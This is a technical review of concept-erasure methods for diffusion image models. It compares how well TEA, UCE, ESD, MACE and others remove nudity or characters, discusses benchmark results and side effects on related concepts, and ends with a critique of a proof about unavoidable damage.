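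Srivatsan and colleagues report that STEREO largely preserves the model's other abilities. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a rival method, finds that STEREO trades image quality for robustness. Lu and colleagues' results support this criticism, since unrelated concepts were recognisable in only 52.8% of STEREO's images.

### TEA: making unsafe prompts look like safe ones

Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), by Farashah and colleagues, also trains only the text encoder, but training takes about five seconds and doesn't need adversarial prompts. For nudity, a language model wrote 50 unsafe prompts and five safe counterparts for each, such as "woman in floral summer dress in garden" for "topless woman in garden".

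A small network, the discriminator, learns to classify token vectors as coming from unsafe or safe prompts. The encoder learns to produce vectors that the discriminator can't distinguish. A preservation loss keeps the vectors of safe prompts close to their original values.

Farashah and colleagues justify this with a bound:

$$R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{anchor}} + D$$

$R_{\text{target}}$ is the probability that an unsafe prompt produces the target, and $R_{\text{anchor}}$ is the probability that a safe prompt does. $D$ is the largest difference that any classifier of the encoded prompts can achieve between the share of unsafe prompts it flags and the share of safe prompts it flags. If the best classifier flags 52% of the unsafe prompts and 48% of the safe ones, $D$ is 0.04. With this $D$, if the safe prompts never produce nudity, the unsafe ones produce it at most 4% of the time.

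The guarantee applies only to prompts like those in the two sets, and the small discriminator may miss differences that a better classifier would detect. Measuring how well TEA handles other wordings therefore requires experiments.

Changing only the unsafe word is not enough, because the encoder mixes information about that word into the vectors of the words after it. In "a nude woman in a forest", for example, the vector for "woman" also carries information about "nude". When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the unsafe words, 28.3% of one set of adversarial prompts still worked, compared with 1.2% when they aligned every token.

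On three sets of such prompts, TEA reduced the average success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.6% to 1.1%. AdvUnlearn did almost as well, at 1.4%, but its CLIP score fell from 31.45 to 29.17, while TEA's fell to 30.72. Erasing ten celebrities with TEA lowered the recognition rate for 100 others from 89.8% to 82.6%.

TEA has better evidence on newer models than the other methods here. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the average success rate from 42.8% to 7.5% but also reduced image quality somewhat. Farashah and colleagues then loaded the same encoders into FLUX.1-dev without further training. LlavaGuard flagged 0.3%, 0.8% and 16.5% of the images from the three sets, down from 11.5%, 20.7% and 46.8%. Farashah and colleagues did not establish whether the erasure survives retraining.

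### Meta-unlearning: making relearning harder

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* that an erased model relearns nudity easily when retrained, partly because it still knows related harmless concepts such as skin. They also observed erased concepts returning after fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless data, so a developer who customises a model after erasing something should repeat the tests.

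Their method adds a second objective to an existing one such as ESD or UCE. During training, the program simulates what would happen if somebody fine-tuned the model on the target, and then minimises:

$$-\mathcal{L}(\theta^{\text{FT}}; D_{\text{target}}) - \zeta \left[ \mathcal{L}(\theta^{\text{FT}}; D_{\text{keep}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_{\text{keep}}) \right]$$

- $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\theta^{\text{FT}}$ is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning.
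- $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training error.
- $D_{\text{target}}$ contains pictures of the target, and $D_{\text{keep}}$ contains pictures of harmless concepts.
- $\zeta$ sets the weight of the second part.

The first part keeps the error on the target high even after fine-tuning. The second rewards the model for getting worse at harmless concepts if somebody retrains it on the target. Suppose the target is nudity, and the gradient of the error is (1, 0) for nudity and (−0.5, 0.8) for skin. A fine-tuning step of size 0.1 against the gradient for nudity reduces the error for nudity by 0.1 but raises the error for skin by 0.05. Relearning nudity then damages the model's knowledge of skin, which it needs to generate nudity.

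Until somebody retrains the model, it should behave like any other erased model. The method takes extra computation because the program has to simulate fine-tuning and calculate gradients through it. It may also harm honest users, since fine-tuning on medical photographs, for example, could set off the same damage. Gao and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. They designed the objective to slow relearning, and someone willing to train for longer may still succeed.

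### Safety guidance on a model that is already erased

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from a concept during generation adds protection after the concept has been erased. They erased nudity at four strengths with DUO, which fine-tunes the model to prefer safe images over matching unsafe ones. They then added steering, using either SLD's Medium setting or SAFREE, and generated images from 95 adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of images in which NudeNet found no nudity.

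| Strength of erasure | DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | With SLD, learned vector | With SAFREE, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Strong | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Weak | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| Weakest | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |

SLD added at most five percentage points, and SAFREE made two of the four models less safe. With 95 prompts, a one-point difference is one image, but SAFREE's drop from 92.6% to 84.2% is eight images.

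Shin and colleagues explain that an erased model no longer responds to the words that the guidance relies on. In the earlier numerical example, SLD applied a correction because the predictions for the user's prompt (0.30) and the unsafe text (0.295) differed by less than the threshold of 0.01. Suppose erasure moves the prediction for the unsafe text to 0.11, while a differently worded prompt still gives 0.30. The predictions now differ by 0.19, so SLD treats the prompt as safe and applies no correction.

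This explanation fits SLD better than SAFREE, which compares text embeddings instead of the network's predictions. SAFREE more likely fails because the prompts that still work on an erased model are mostly ones that don't depend on the listed words.

For violence, the paper's title is too strong. On 150 violent I2P prompts, adding SLD guidance to the most weakly erased version of DUO raised its share of safe images from 18.7% to 58.0%, but lowered their similarity to the original model's images from 0.917 to 0.832 (1 means identical). The next stronger version of DUO did about as well without SLD, with 61.3% safe images and a similarity of 0.820.

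The proposed remedy replaces the list of unsafe words with a vector, learned from example images, that still represents the concept inside the erased model. The last two columns of the table show a large improvement, but part of it comes from changing the images more. For nudity, the weakest erasure with SLD and the learned vector gave 93.7% safe images at a similarity of 0.712, compared with 92.6% at 0.696 for the strong erasure alone. The gain for violence was clearer, with 88.0% at 0.693 compared with 75.3% at 0.632.

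Learning the vector takes about 15 minutes per model and requires a set of unsafe images (77 for nudity). A vector learned from one version of DUO also worked on the other three versions. The vector can also make the original model draw the concept, so a developer should keep it on the server and never publish it with the weights.

Shin and colleagues tested only one erasure method, so guidance may work better after UCE or ESD, but it may still add little protection. A developer can check this before combining the two safeguards by running the erased model with and without guidance on prompts that avoid the target's name, and comparing the share of safe images and how much the images change. If guidance adds little, an output checker is probably a better second layer, because it doesn't depend on what the model still associates with a word.

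## Measuring the damage to everything else

A model that no longer draws Mickey Mouse under any wording may also have lost the ability to draw other things. Researchers usually check for such damage by measuring FID and the CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the CLIP score on 30,000 such captions to check general quality after removing unsafe content, and *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* uses both measures after removing nudity.

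### What FID and the CLIP score overlook

FID reduces each set of images to the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of its features, and compares the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \left\| \mu_1 - \mu_2 \right\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left( \Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\, (\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2} \right)$$

Suppose set 1 comes from the original model and set 2 from an edited one, and the edit changed 1% of the pictures, all in the same direction. The mean then moves by a hundredth of that change. The formula squares the difference, so the first term is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if every picture had changed. The second term also responds weakly to rare changes.

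FID also doesn't measure whether each image matches its caption. If a model generated the same images but for the wrong captions, its FID would not change. The CLIP score would detect the mismatch, but it is also an average. If the score falls from 0.31 to 0.20 for one caption in a hundred, the average drops by about 0.001, which is too little to notice.

A model can have a good FID score even when erasure has damaged related concepts. When researchers used MACE to erase cartoon characters, the average FID was 12.99, slightly better than the original model's 13.20. But for words close in meaning or appearance to the erased character, the share of images that showed the requested concept fell from 57.8% to 38.3%.

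### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

The MACE figures come from the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, in which Moon, Lee and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The benchmark covers 33 target concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images).

Each concept has about 16,000 prompts. A language model produces 10,000 of them by listing attributes such as clothing and surroundings, then combining up to three into a scene, for example Pikachu in a knight's armour with a sword. Translating 1,000 of these into five languages adds 5,000, and an adversarial method generates the last 1,000.

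Moon and colleagues judge each method from six perspectives:

- Faithfulness is how often the target still appears, and how good the images look.
- Alignment is how well the images match their prompts, with and without the target.
- Pinpoint-ness is how well the model still draws concepts close to the target.
- Multilingual robustness is how rarely translated prompts bring the target back.
- Attack robustness is the same for adversarial prompts.
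- Efficiency is the time, memory and storage that erasure takes.

The main results are averages over the four categories. The target proportion is the share of images that still contain the target, so lower is better. Higher is better for pinpoint-ness and selective alignment, which are both explained below.

| Method | Target proportion | Pinpoint-ness | Selective alignment | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
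| None | 64.9% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 13.2 |
| Concept ablation | 30.1% | 52.8% | 60.1% | 14.2 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 57.7% | 13.8 |
| SLD | 22.8% | 50.2% | 56.9% | 16.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 50.8% | 32.6 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 56.6% | 15.3 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 54.8% | 14.5 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 49.7% | 15.2 |

The three methods that erase the least of the target keep about 85% to 90% of the original pinpoint-ness, while the other four keep 53% or less. Receler's true FID is probably closer to 14.6, because its published values for SpongeBob and Stitch are far above those for the other eight characters and almost exactly match Selective Amnesia's.

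The averages hide large differences between categories. UCE's 25.0% is the average of 0.1% for celebrities, 3.4% for characters, 36.3% for styles and 60.3% for unsafe content. Moon and colleagues also rank the methods on nine measures, and UCE has the best average rank even though it comes sixth of seven at removing the target. The average rank is therefore of little use to a developer who is legally required to remove something.

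The detectors also have weaknesses. For characters and styles, a vision-language model compares each new image with three that the original model made from the same prompt. In a separate check, it recognised 83% of the characters and 82% of the styles, so the true target proportions may be somewhat higher. Some style prompts also include a request for a picture of the painter, and in one published example the detector classifies an image as Manet's style partly because it shows a bearded man in a hat.

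Concept ablation worked much less well for two celebrities when the prompts were translated from English. Taylor Swift was recognisable in 2.1% of images from English prompts but 44.4% from translated prompts, and Tom Cruise in 0.5% and 37.5%. Their names are the same in all these languages, so the words around a name may affect whether erasure works. However, the other eight celebrities stayed below 10%, and a fault in the Swift and Cruise models could also explain the result.

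### Selective alignment: the rest of the prompt

Selective alignment measures whether the other objects in a prompt still appear in the image when the prompt also names the target. A language model lists every physical object in the prompt except the target and writes a question about each one. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. If the target is Sonic and the prompt describes him wearing sunglasses and sitting on a rock by a lake with a fish in it, an image with the sunglasses, rock and lake but no fish scores 75%, whether or not Sonic appears.

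Six-CD's in-prompt CLIP score measures the same problem with a single overall similarity score, while selective alignment identifies which objects are missing. Moon and colleagues don't apply selective alignment to unsafe content, because nudity or violence usually affects the whole scene.

Four of the seven methods score higher than the original model. Moon and colleagues suspect that drawing the target makes it harder for the model to fit in everything else. The difference is clearest for Pikachu prompts, where the original model drew 37.1% of the other objects and the model with Pikachu erased by MACE drew 73.4%. The original's score is therefore not an upper limit, and a model that only matches it after erasure may still have lost some of its ability to draw other objects.

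Results for individual concepts can also be much worse than the average. When UCE erased Buzz Lightyear, the share of other objects fell from 54.2% to 34.0%, and when ESD erased it, the share fell to 29.8%. Receler has the lowest average, despite its protective mask.

### Pinpoint-ness and the missing banana

To measure pinpoint-ness, Moon and colleagues take the 100 words in WordNet, a large English dictionary database, with the highest CLIP similarity to the target. After erasure, the model generates ten images for each word from the prompt "a photo of [word]", and the score is the share of images that show what the word means. Earlier tests, including Receler's own, often used objects unrelated to the target, so they could miss damage to concepts close to it.

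Erasing Pikachu had side effects that few developers would think to check. The table shows how many of ten pictures contained the requested thing.

| Prompt word | Original | SLD | Concept ablation | UCE | MACE | ESD | Selective Amnesia | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lemon | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Yellow bird | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
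| Bunny | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Mickey | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In a set of examples made from the same starting noise, the models that had Pikachu erased by ESD, Receler and Selective Amnesia drew no banana, and MACE's model drew one in the wrong colour. Moon and colleagues conclude that the models lost the colour yellow along with Pikachu. This can't be the whole explanation, because ESD's model still drew a yellow bird eight times out of ten.

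With ten pictures per word, SLD's drop from eight bananas to five could easily be chance, but Receler's drop to one is very unlikely to be. The researchers also picked these words by hand as good illustrations. Across all 100 words, Receler's score for Pikachu fell from 76.5% to 52.8%, a serious but much smaller drop. Its FID was 13.27, against the original model's 13.20, so a developer who checked only the FID would have missed the damage.

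Some losses are less surprising. After Mickey Mouse was erased, the models edited with UCE, ESD, MACE and Receler never drew Minnie Mouse, whom the original model drew nine times out of ten. Disney might want Minnie removed too, so losing a related concept is not always damage. The losses from erasing unsafe content are harder to justify. The model edited with ESD could no longer draw a baby, a doll or a machine in any of ten attempts.

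UCE's good average is partly due to weak erasure, at least for styles, where it reduced the share of images containing the target only from 63.8% to 36.3%. In *UnlearnCanvas*, a 2024 benchmark, UCE removed the target style from 98.4% of images, but accuracy was only 60.2% on other styles and 47.7% on objects. For characters, UCE did well at both erasure and preservation in the newer benchmark, leaving the target in 3.4% of images while pinpoint-ness fell only from 57.8% to 50.3%.

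### Why the benchmarks disagree about UCE and nudity

UCE removed almost none of the unsafe content in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, where the rate fell only from 64.7% to 60.3%. For nudity alone, it went from 51.5% to 51.4%. Yet UCE is among the better methods for nudity in Six-CD. The two tests differ in at least three ways:

| | Holistic Unlearning Benchmark | Six-CD |
|---|---|---|
| Erased from one model | Nudity, violent and disturbing content together | One category at a time |
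| Nudity prompts | Written by a language model | Collected, then selected because they produced nudity |
| Detector for nudity | Q16 | NudeNet |
| Nudity before and after UCE | 51.5% and 51.4% | 81.0% and 10.5% |
| Other unsafe content before and after UCE | Violent: 71.8% and 68.2%; disturbing: 70.9% and 61.4% | Harm: 76.8% and 53.6% |

The choice of detector probably matters a great deal. Q16 is a general detector trained on almost no nudity, so it may flag a gloomy picture whether or not the person in it is dressed. If so, removing the nudity would hardly change the rate at which it flags images. Six-CD also uses Q16 for harm, and UCE looks weak on that measure in both benchmarks.

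The detector can't be the only cause, because SLD, ESD and Receler did lower Q16's rate on the same nudity prompts, to between 16% and 23%. SLD steers away from violence and hate as well as nudity, which would lower Q16's rate in any case. ESD and Receler damaged the model so much that some of their reduction may come from a general loss of image content.

The prompts and the combined edit may account for the rest. UCE changes what particular words produce, and prompts written around themes can describe a nude scene without those words. It is also harder to cover three broad categories with one edit. Running NudeNet on the benchmark's existing images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the detector.

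Until someone does that, developers can reasonably trust UCE against prompts that ask for nudity fairly directly, since other evaluations discussed below agree with Six-CD on this. Neither benchmark supports relying on UCE for violence.

### Counting, positions and colours

After a concept is erased, a model may still draw bananas and dogs but fail to draw a green banana next to a brown dog. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of damage after removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods, one of them in two variants. They used T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, two collections of prompts about several objects, their properties and their positions, and left out any prompt that mentioned nudity.

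The table shows a selection of the results. The second column is the share of 200 nudity prompts from I2P that no longer produced nudity. The next three are T2I-CompBench++ scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Nudity removed | Colours | Positions in the picture | Counting | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 18.04 |
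| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 18.34 |
| Receler | 95.0% | 0.289 | 0.090 | 0.433 | 18.18 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.358 | 18.82 |
| ADV | 100% | 0.171 | 0.052 | 0.225 | 18.48 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 73.11 |

ADV, which appears to be AdvUnlearn, gives the strongest reason not to rely on FID. Its FID is only 0.6 above the original model's, but its scores fell by 52% for colours, 56% for positions and 50% for counting. EraseDiff has collapsed completely, and even FID shows that. Its CLIP score on harmless Six-CD prompts was still 0.140, compared with 0.247 for the original, so a seemingly moderate drop in CLIP score can mean that almost nothing works.

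ADV's scores for colours and counting fell less on GenEval, by 8% each, probably because GenEval's prompts for these skills involve only one kind of object, while those in T2I-CompBench++ often combine several. ADV's score for drawing two different objects together fell by 43%. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that it often leaves out the first object in a prompt.

Averaged over all 17 edited models, scores fell by 41% for positions, 29% for colours, 26% for textures and 23% for counting. A few ruined models inflate these averages. The median loss is 31% for positions and 15% for colours but under 5% for counting, so most methods hardly affect counting.

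The losses for positions need some caution because the original model was already poor at them. Its GenEval score of 0.033 corresponds to about 13 correct images out of 400, so UCE's 38.5% loss is a difference of about five images. Scores for shapes rose in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 18.5%, and there is no obvious reason why removing nudity should improve them, so some of the smaller changes in either direction are probably noise.

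The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite the nudity prompts to be harmless, changing "a naked man" to "a man", for example. This tested whether the edit had damaged harmless ideas closely related to the target. With these prompts, the score for how well images matched the text fell by 2% for UCE, 37% for MACE and 65% for ADV.

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and preserving these skills. The pattern holds for many methods, but not all. ACE removed nudity for all but one of the 200 prompts, and its average on T2I-CompBench++ equalled the original model's, although it got worse at positions. The study did not include adversarial prompts, so ACE may perform less well when someone deliberately tries to bypass it.

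### eval-unlearn: twelve methods under one protocol

Much of the disagreement between papers comes from different prompts, detectors and settings. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs twelve methods through the same procedure. All of them use Stable Diffusion 1.4 except SLD, which uses its own version of the model. The library's nine measures cover ordinary I2P prompts, three kinds of adversarial prompts, image quality, how well images match their text, and how well the model retains other concepts. The library saves the full settings with every result, and researchers can add a method or measure without changing the core code.

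The *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* publishes results for nudity. The selection below shows the share of I2P prompts and of adversarial MMA-Diffusion prompts that still produced nudity. The ranking combines safety and quality.

| Rank | Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SSD | 0% | 8% | 157.9 | 25.48 |
| 2 | MACE | 4% | 8% | 133.2 | 26.35 |
| 3 | SLD | 2% | 0% | 133.4 | 25.80 |
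| 4 | UCE | 6% | 8% | 129.7 | 27.16 |
| 5 | AdvUnlearn | 6% | 25% | 126.2 | 25.83 |
| 9 | ESD | 0% | 0% | 242.1 | 21.36 |
| 10 | Concept ablation | 20% | 50% | 126.8 | 26.13 |
| 12 | Concept Steerers | 0% | 0% | 236.6 | 15.62 |

SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the target, and Concept Steerers uses a sparse autoencoder, as SAeUron does. The three methods that stopped every nudity prompt in all the published tests were ESD, Concept Steerers and TraSCE, a guidance method. They also have three of the four worst FIDs and the three worst CLIP scores, so broken images probably account for much of their safety.

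The test sets seem to be very small. The I2P rates are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 prompts, and the MMA-Diffusion rates fit just 12. SSD leads MACE by 0.004 points on a scale from 0 to 1, far too little to rank one above the other. The FIDs are also several times higher than in other studies. According to its documentation, Eval-Learn uses 1,000 images by default, and small samples inflate the FID. The leaderboard has no row for the unmodified model, so it doesn't show how much damage the erasure caused.

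A shared procedure doesn't guarantee that each method runs at its best settings. ESD has the worst FID on the leaderboard, but it nearly matched the original model in tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues. AdvUnlearn has the best FID on the leaderboard, but that does little to offset the losses in colours and counting described above.

Mansi and colleagues leave newer models to future work, and the other benchmarks in this section get nearly all their evidence about side effects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Erasure can also damage newer models. ESD-style training against seven kinds of harm left Z-Image unable to follow most prompts.

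### Tests to run before accepting an erased model

A developer should decide in advance how much loss is acceptable on each of the following tests, and reject the model if it fails any of them. Averaging the scores could let a very good FID offset a failure on another test, such as not drawing a banana when the prompt asks for one.

1. Run every test on the original model too, with the same prompts and starting noise. Otherwise there is no way to distinguish damage from things the model could never draw.
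2. Test the target with its name, descriptions that avoid the name, translations and adversarial prompts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) recommends including narrower versions, such as "red car" after erasing "car". Use a detector made for the concept, report nudity and violence separately, and look at a sample of the images.
3. Put the target into prompts with three or four other objects and count how many of the others appear. Compare the result with the same prompts without the target, since the original model may leave objects out when it draws the target.
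4. Draw the 100 words closest to the target, some things that share its colour or shape, and whatever the product's users request most. Ten pictures per word are enough to find suspicious cases, but a fall from 80% to 60% could easily be chance at that size, so draw a hundred for each suspicious word. Report the important neighbours one by one. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) does this after erasing Snoopy, with separate results for Mickey, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators.
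5. Use harmless prompts with two objects in different colours, objects in stated positions, and stated numbers of objects. Include harmless rewrites of the unsafe prompts.
6. Measure FID and the CLIP score on ordinary captions, with the same number of images for both models. A large change is a reason to reject the model at once, but a small one is no reason to skip the other tests.

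## Forgetting of related concepts and whether it can be avoided

A model that has forgotten horses often draws donkeys badly too. Testing can reveal the loss, but it doesn't show whether another method would have avoided it. Several research groups have built methods that aim to preserve related concepts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can preserve them completely.

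### What else changes when a concept goes

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* measures the damage from erasure with a benchmark called SEE. The benchmark combines 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056. The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt with each edited model. They checked what the images showed using CLIP and three vision-language models, which gave similar results.

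SEE arranges its concepts in a tree. Erasing "car" should also remove red cars and small wooden cars, but buses and forks should stay. A separate test uses prompts with two objects, such as a wooden bench and a bird, and checks whether the bird comes out wooden. These are the results according to CLIP:

| Method | Target and its variants still drawn | Other concepts still drawn | Attribute on the wrong object |
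|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Every method erased the target incompletely and also damaged concepts it should have kept, especially those closest to the target. The edited models could often still draw the target from prompts more specific than the erased name. In one example, erasing "bird" still left every model able to draw a red bird. After "blue couch" was erased, none of them could draw a blue chair.

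The averages for other concepts are hard to reconcile with later results. On the same model, Wang and colleagues found that UCE, ESD and AdvUnlearn preserved at least 97% of unrelated objects, such as cactuses and police cars. SEE's prompts are harder because many of them specify three attributes, and an edit may disturb a large blue metallic fork more readily than a plain one. The finding that concepts closer to the erased one suffer more damage is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

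Erasing a whole category hardly worked. After the researchers erased "vehicle", CLIP still detected a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the images from prompts such as "car" and "red car", compared with 96% before erasure. In seven of the eleven categories (the paper's text says eight), every method left the category recognisable in more than 80% of images. A developer who wants to block all vehicles has to list cars, buses and bicycles separately.

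Erasing the items on such a list one after another also helps. When the researchers erased all 63 attribute variants of "teddy bear" together, the models still drew bears, but none did when the variants were erased one by one. Each extra edit can make the model worse at drawing other toys, so the developer should repeat the tests on related concepts after the last edit.

The misplaced attributes may partly follow from successful erasure. Once the bench is gone, "wooden" is still in the prompt, and the bird is the only object left for it to describe. The attention maps are consistent with this, since the attention for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird. But successful erasure doesn't explain the differences between methods. RECE removed the target most often in this test, yet it misplaced fewer attributes than SPM, which removed it least often.

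### Overlapping concepts and the coefficient κ

Wang and colleagues trace the damage to the way the network represents related concepts. For each prompt, they record the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through generation and average it over the picture, which gives one vector. A concept's activation region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose pictures show that concept. They widen each region by a radius $\rho$ so that it has a volume. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

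$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\left( R_{\text{target}} \cap R_{\text{others}} \right)}{\mathrm{vol}\left( R_{\text{target}} \right)}$$

Nobody can compute these volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples:

1. They put the target's name into 50 sentences and record the vectors. They do the same for ten candidate neighbours and three unrelated concepts.
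2. They keep the candidates whose average vector lies close to the target's average.
3. They set $\rho$ to the median distance between two of the target's own vectors.
4. They count the share of the target's vectors that have a neighbour's vector within $\rho$.

The estimates are 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. One neighbour can account for most of the overlap. "Mare" alone covers 78% of the vectors for "horse", while each of the six neighbours of "castle", including "palace" and "fortress", covers only 5% to 12%.

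The paper's main theorem connects κ to the least damage that an erasure can cause:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\, (1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

- $\gamma$ is the average distance by which the edit moves the vectors of prompts for other concepts.
- $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- $L$ is the most by which the probability of drawing a concept can change when a vector moves by one unit.

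If κ is above zero, perfect erasure ($\varepsilon$ = 0) always moves other concepts. With $L$ = 0.0033 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, the minimum movement is 0.27 × 0.95 / 0.0033, or about 78, for castle and about 256 for dog. When Wang and colleagues erased these concepts with STEREO, the vectors of neighbouring concepts moved by 75.9 for castle and 257.0 for dog.

$L$ was fitted to the same STEREO measurements, so this close match does not independently test the formula. Some value of $L$ makes the formula exact for any single concept, so the only informative result is that all five concepts gave nearly the same value, between 0.0032 and 0.0035.

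Even that agreement is fragile, because κ and the movements come from different layers. As a sensitivity check, Wang and colleagues also estimated κ at the layer where they measured the movements and got 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With κ from that layer, the fitted $L$ would range from 0.0015 to 0.0050.

AdvUnlearn is a counterexample to the fitted value, $L$ = 0.0033. It erased cats completely, from both direct and indirect prompts. With this value of $L$, the formula requires the neighbours to move by at least 233 for such an erasure, but they moved by only 110.5.

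Wang and colleagues also estimated $L$ separately, by changing the prompts given to the unedited model, and got 0.174 at the middle layer, which makes the minimum for horse 4.4. TRUST, one of the methods they tested, moved the neighbours of horse by 8.8 at that layer, so the bound holds there but is loose.

### Problems in the proof

The proof starts with prompts that make the model draw the target, for example a horse. If erasure lowers the probability of a horse from 1 to $\varepsilon$, and this probability can change by at most $L$ per unit that a prompt's vector moves, then the vectors of those prompts must move by at least $(1 - \varepsilon)/L$.

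When a donkey prompt's vector lies in the region shared with horses, the original model already draws a donkey and no horse, so robust erasure doesn't require that vector to move. Wang and colleagues add this requirement in their Assumption 4.5, under which every vector in the target's region must move a minimum distance, whichever prompt it came from. This assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to prove. An edit that used other information in the network to distinguish donkey prompts from horse prompts could leave the donkey unchanged.

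The definition of $L$ limits the result further. If a horse prompt and a donkey prompt lie within $\rho$ of each other, and only one produces an image of a horse, then $L$ must be at least $1/\rho$. The guaranteed movement is then at most $\rho$, the margin that Wang and colleagues added to the regions.

Another problem is that the proof assumes a bound on shared volume also applies to shared prompts. κ is a share of the target's region, while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. The proof therefore depends on what share of those prompts fall in the overlap, which Appendix G assumes is at least κ. In the paper's vocabulary of 65 concepts, horse has seven neighbours among the other 64, and Wang and colleagues say the overlap with non-neighbours is negligible. Even if every prompt for all seven neighbours fell in the shared region, they would make up 11% of the prompts,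 far below the 81% that the proof requires.

The theorem therefore doesn't prove that damage to neighbours is unavoidable. Movement is also a poor measure of damage. When the target was "dog", ESD moved the neighbours' vectors by 235 and STEREO moved them by 257, but the model kept 93.5% of its accuracy on the neighbours after ESD and only 1.8% after STEREO.

### Thirteen methods compared

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets. They used CLIP to assign each image one of 65 labels. In the table, erasure is the share of images labeled as something other than the target when the prompt named the target. Preservation is the edited model's accuracy on other concepts as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

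| Method | Erasure | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EraseDiff | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
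| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method exceeds both 90% erasure and 80% neighbour preservation on average, though TRUST comes closest. UCE preserves neighbours best but leaves the target in about a fifth of the images. SLD at its Max setting erases the targets almost completely and keeps 58.8% of the neighbours, while STEREO erases about as much and keeps only 18.0%. STEREO's results for individual targets average 98.5% erasure, so the 99.8% figure is probably a slip. Most of STEREO's damage to neighbours was evidently avoidable, since CPE erased the targets just as thoroughly and kept 71.9%.

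Wang and colleagues ran each method at a single setting, so the table can't show the best each could achieve. They also ran UCE without a preserve set, and a developer who lists "donkey" in one might get better results.

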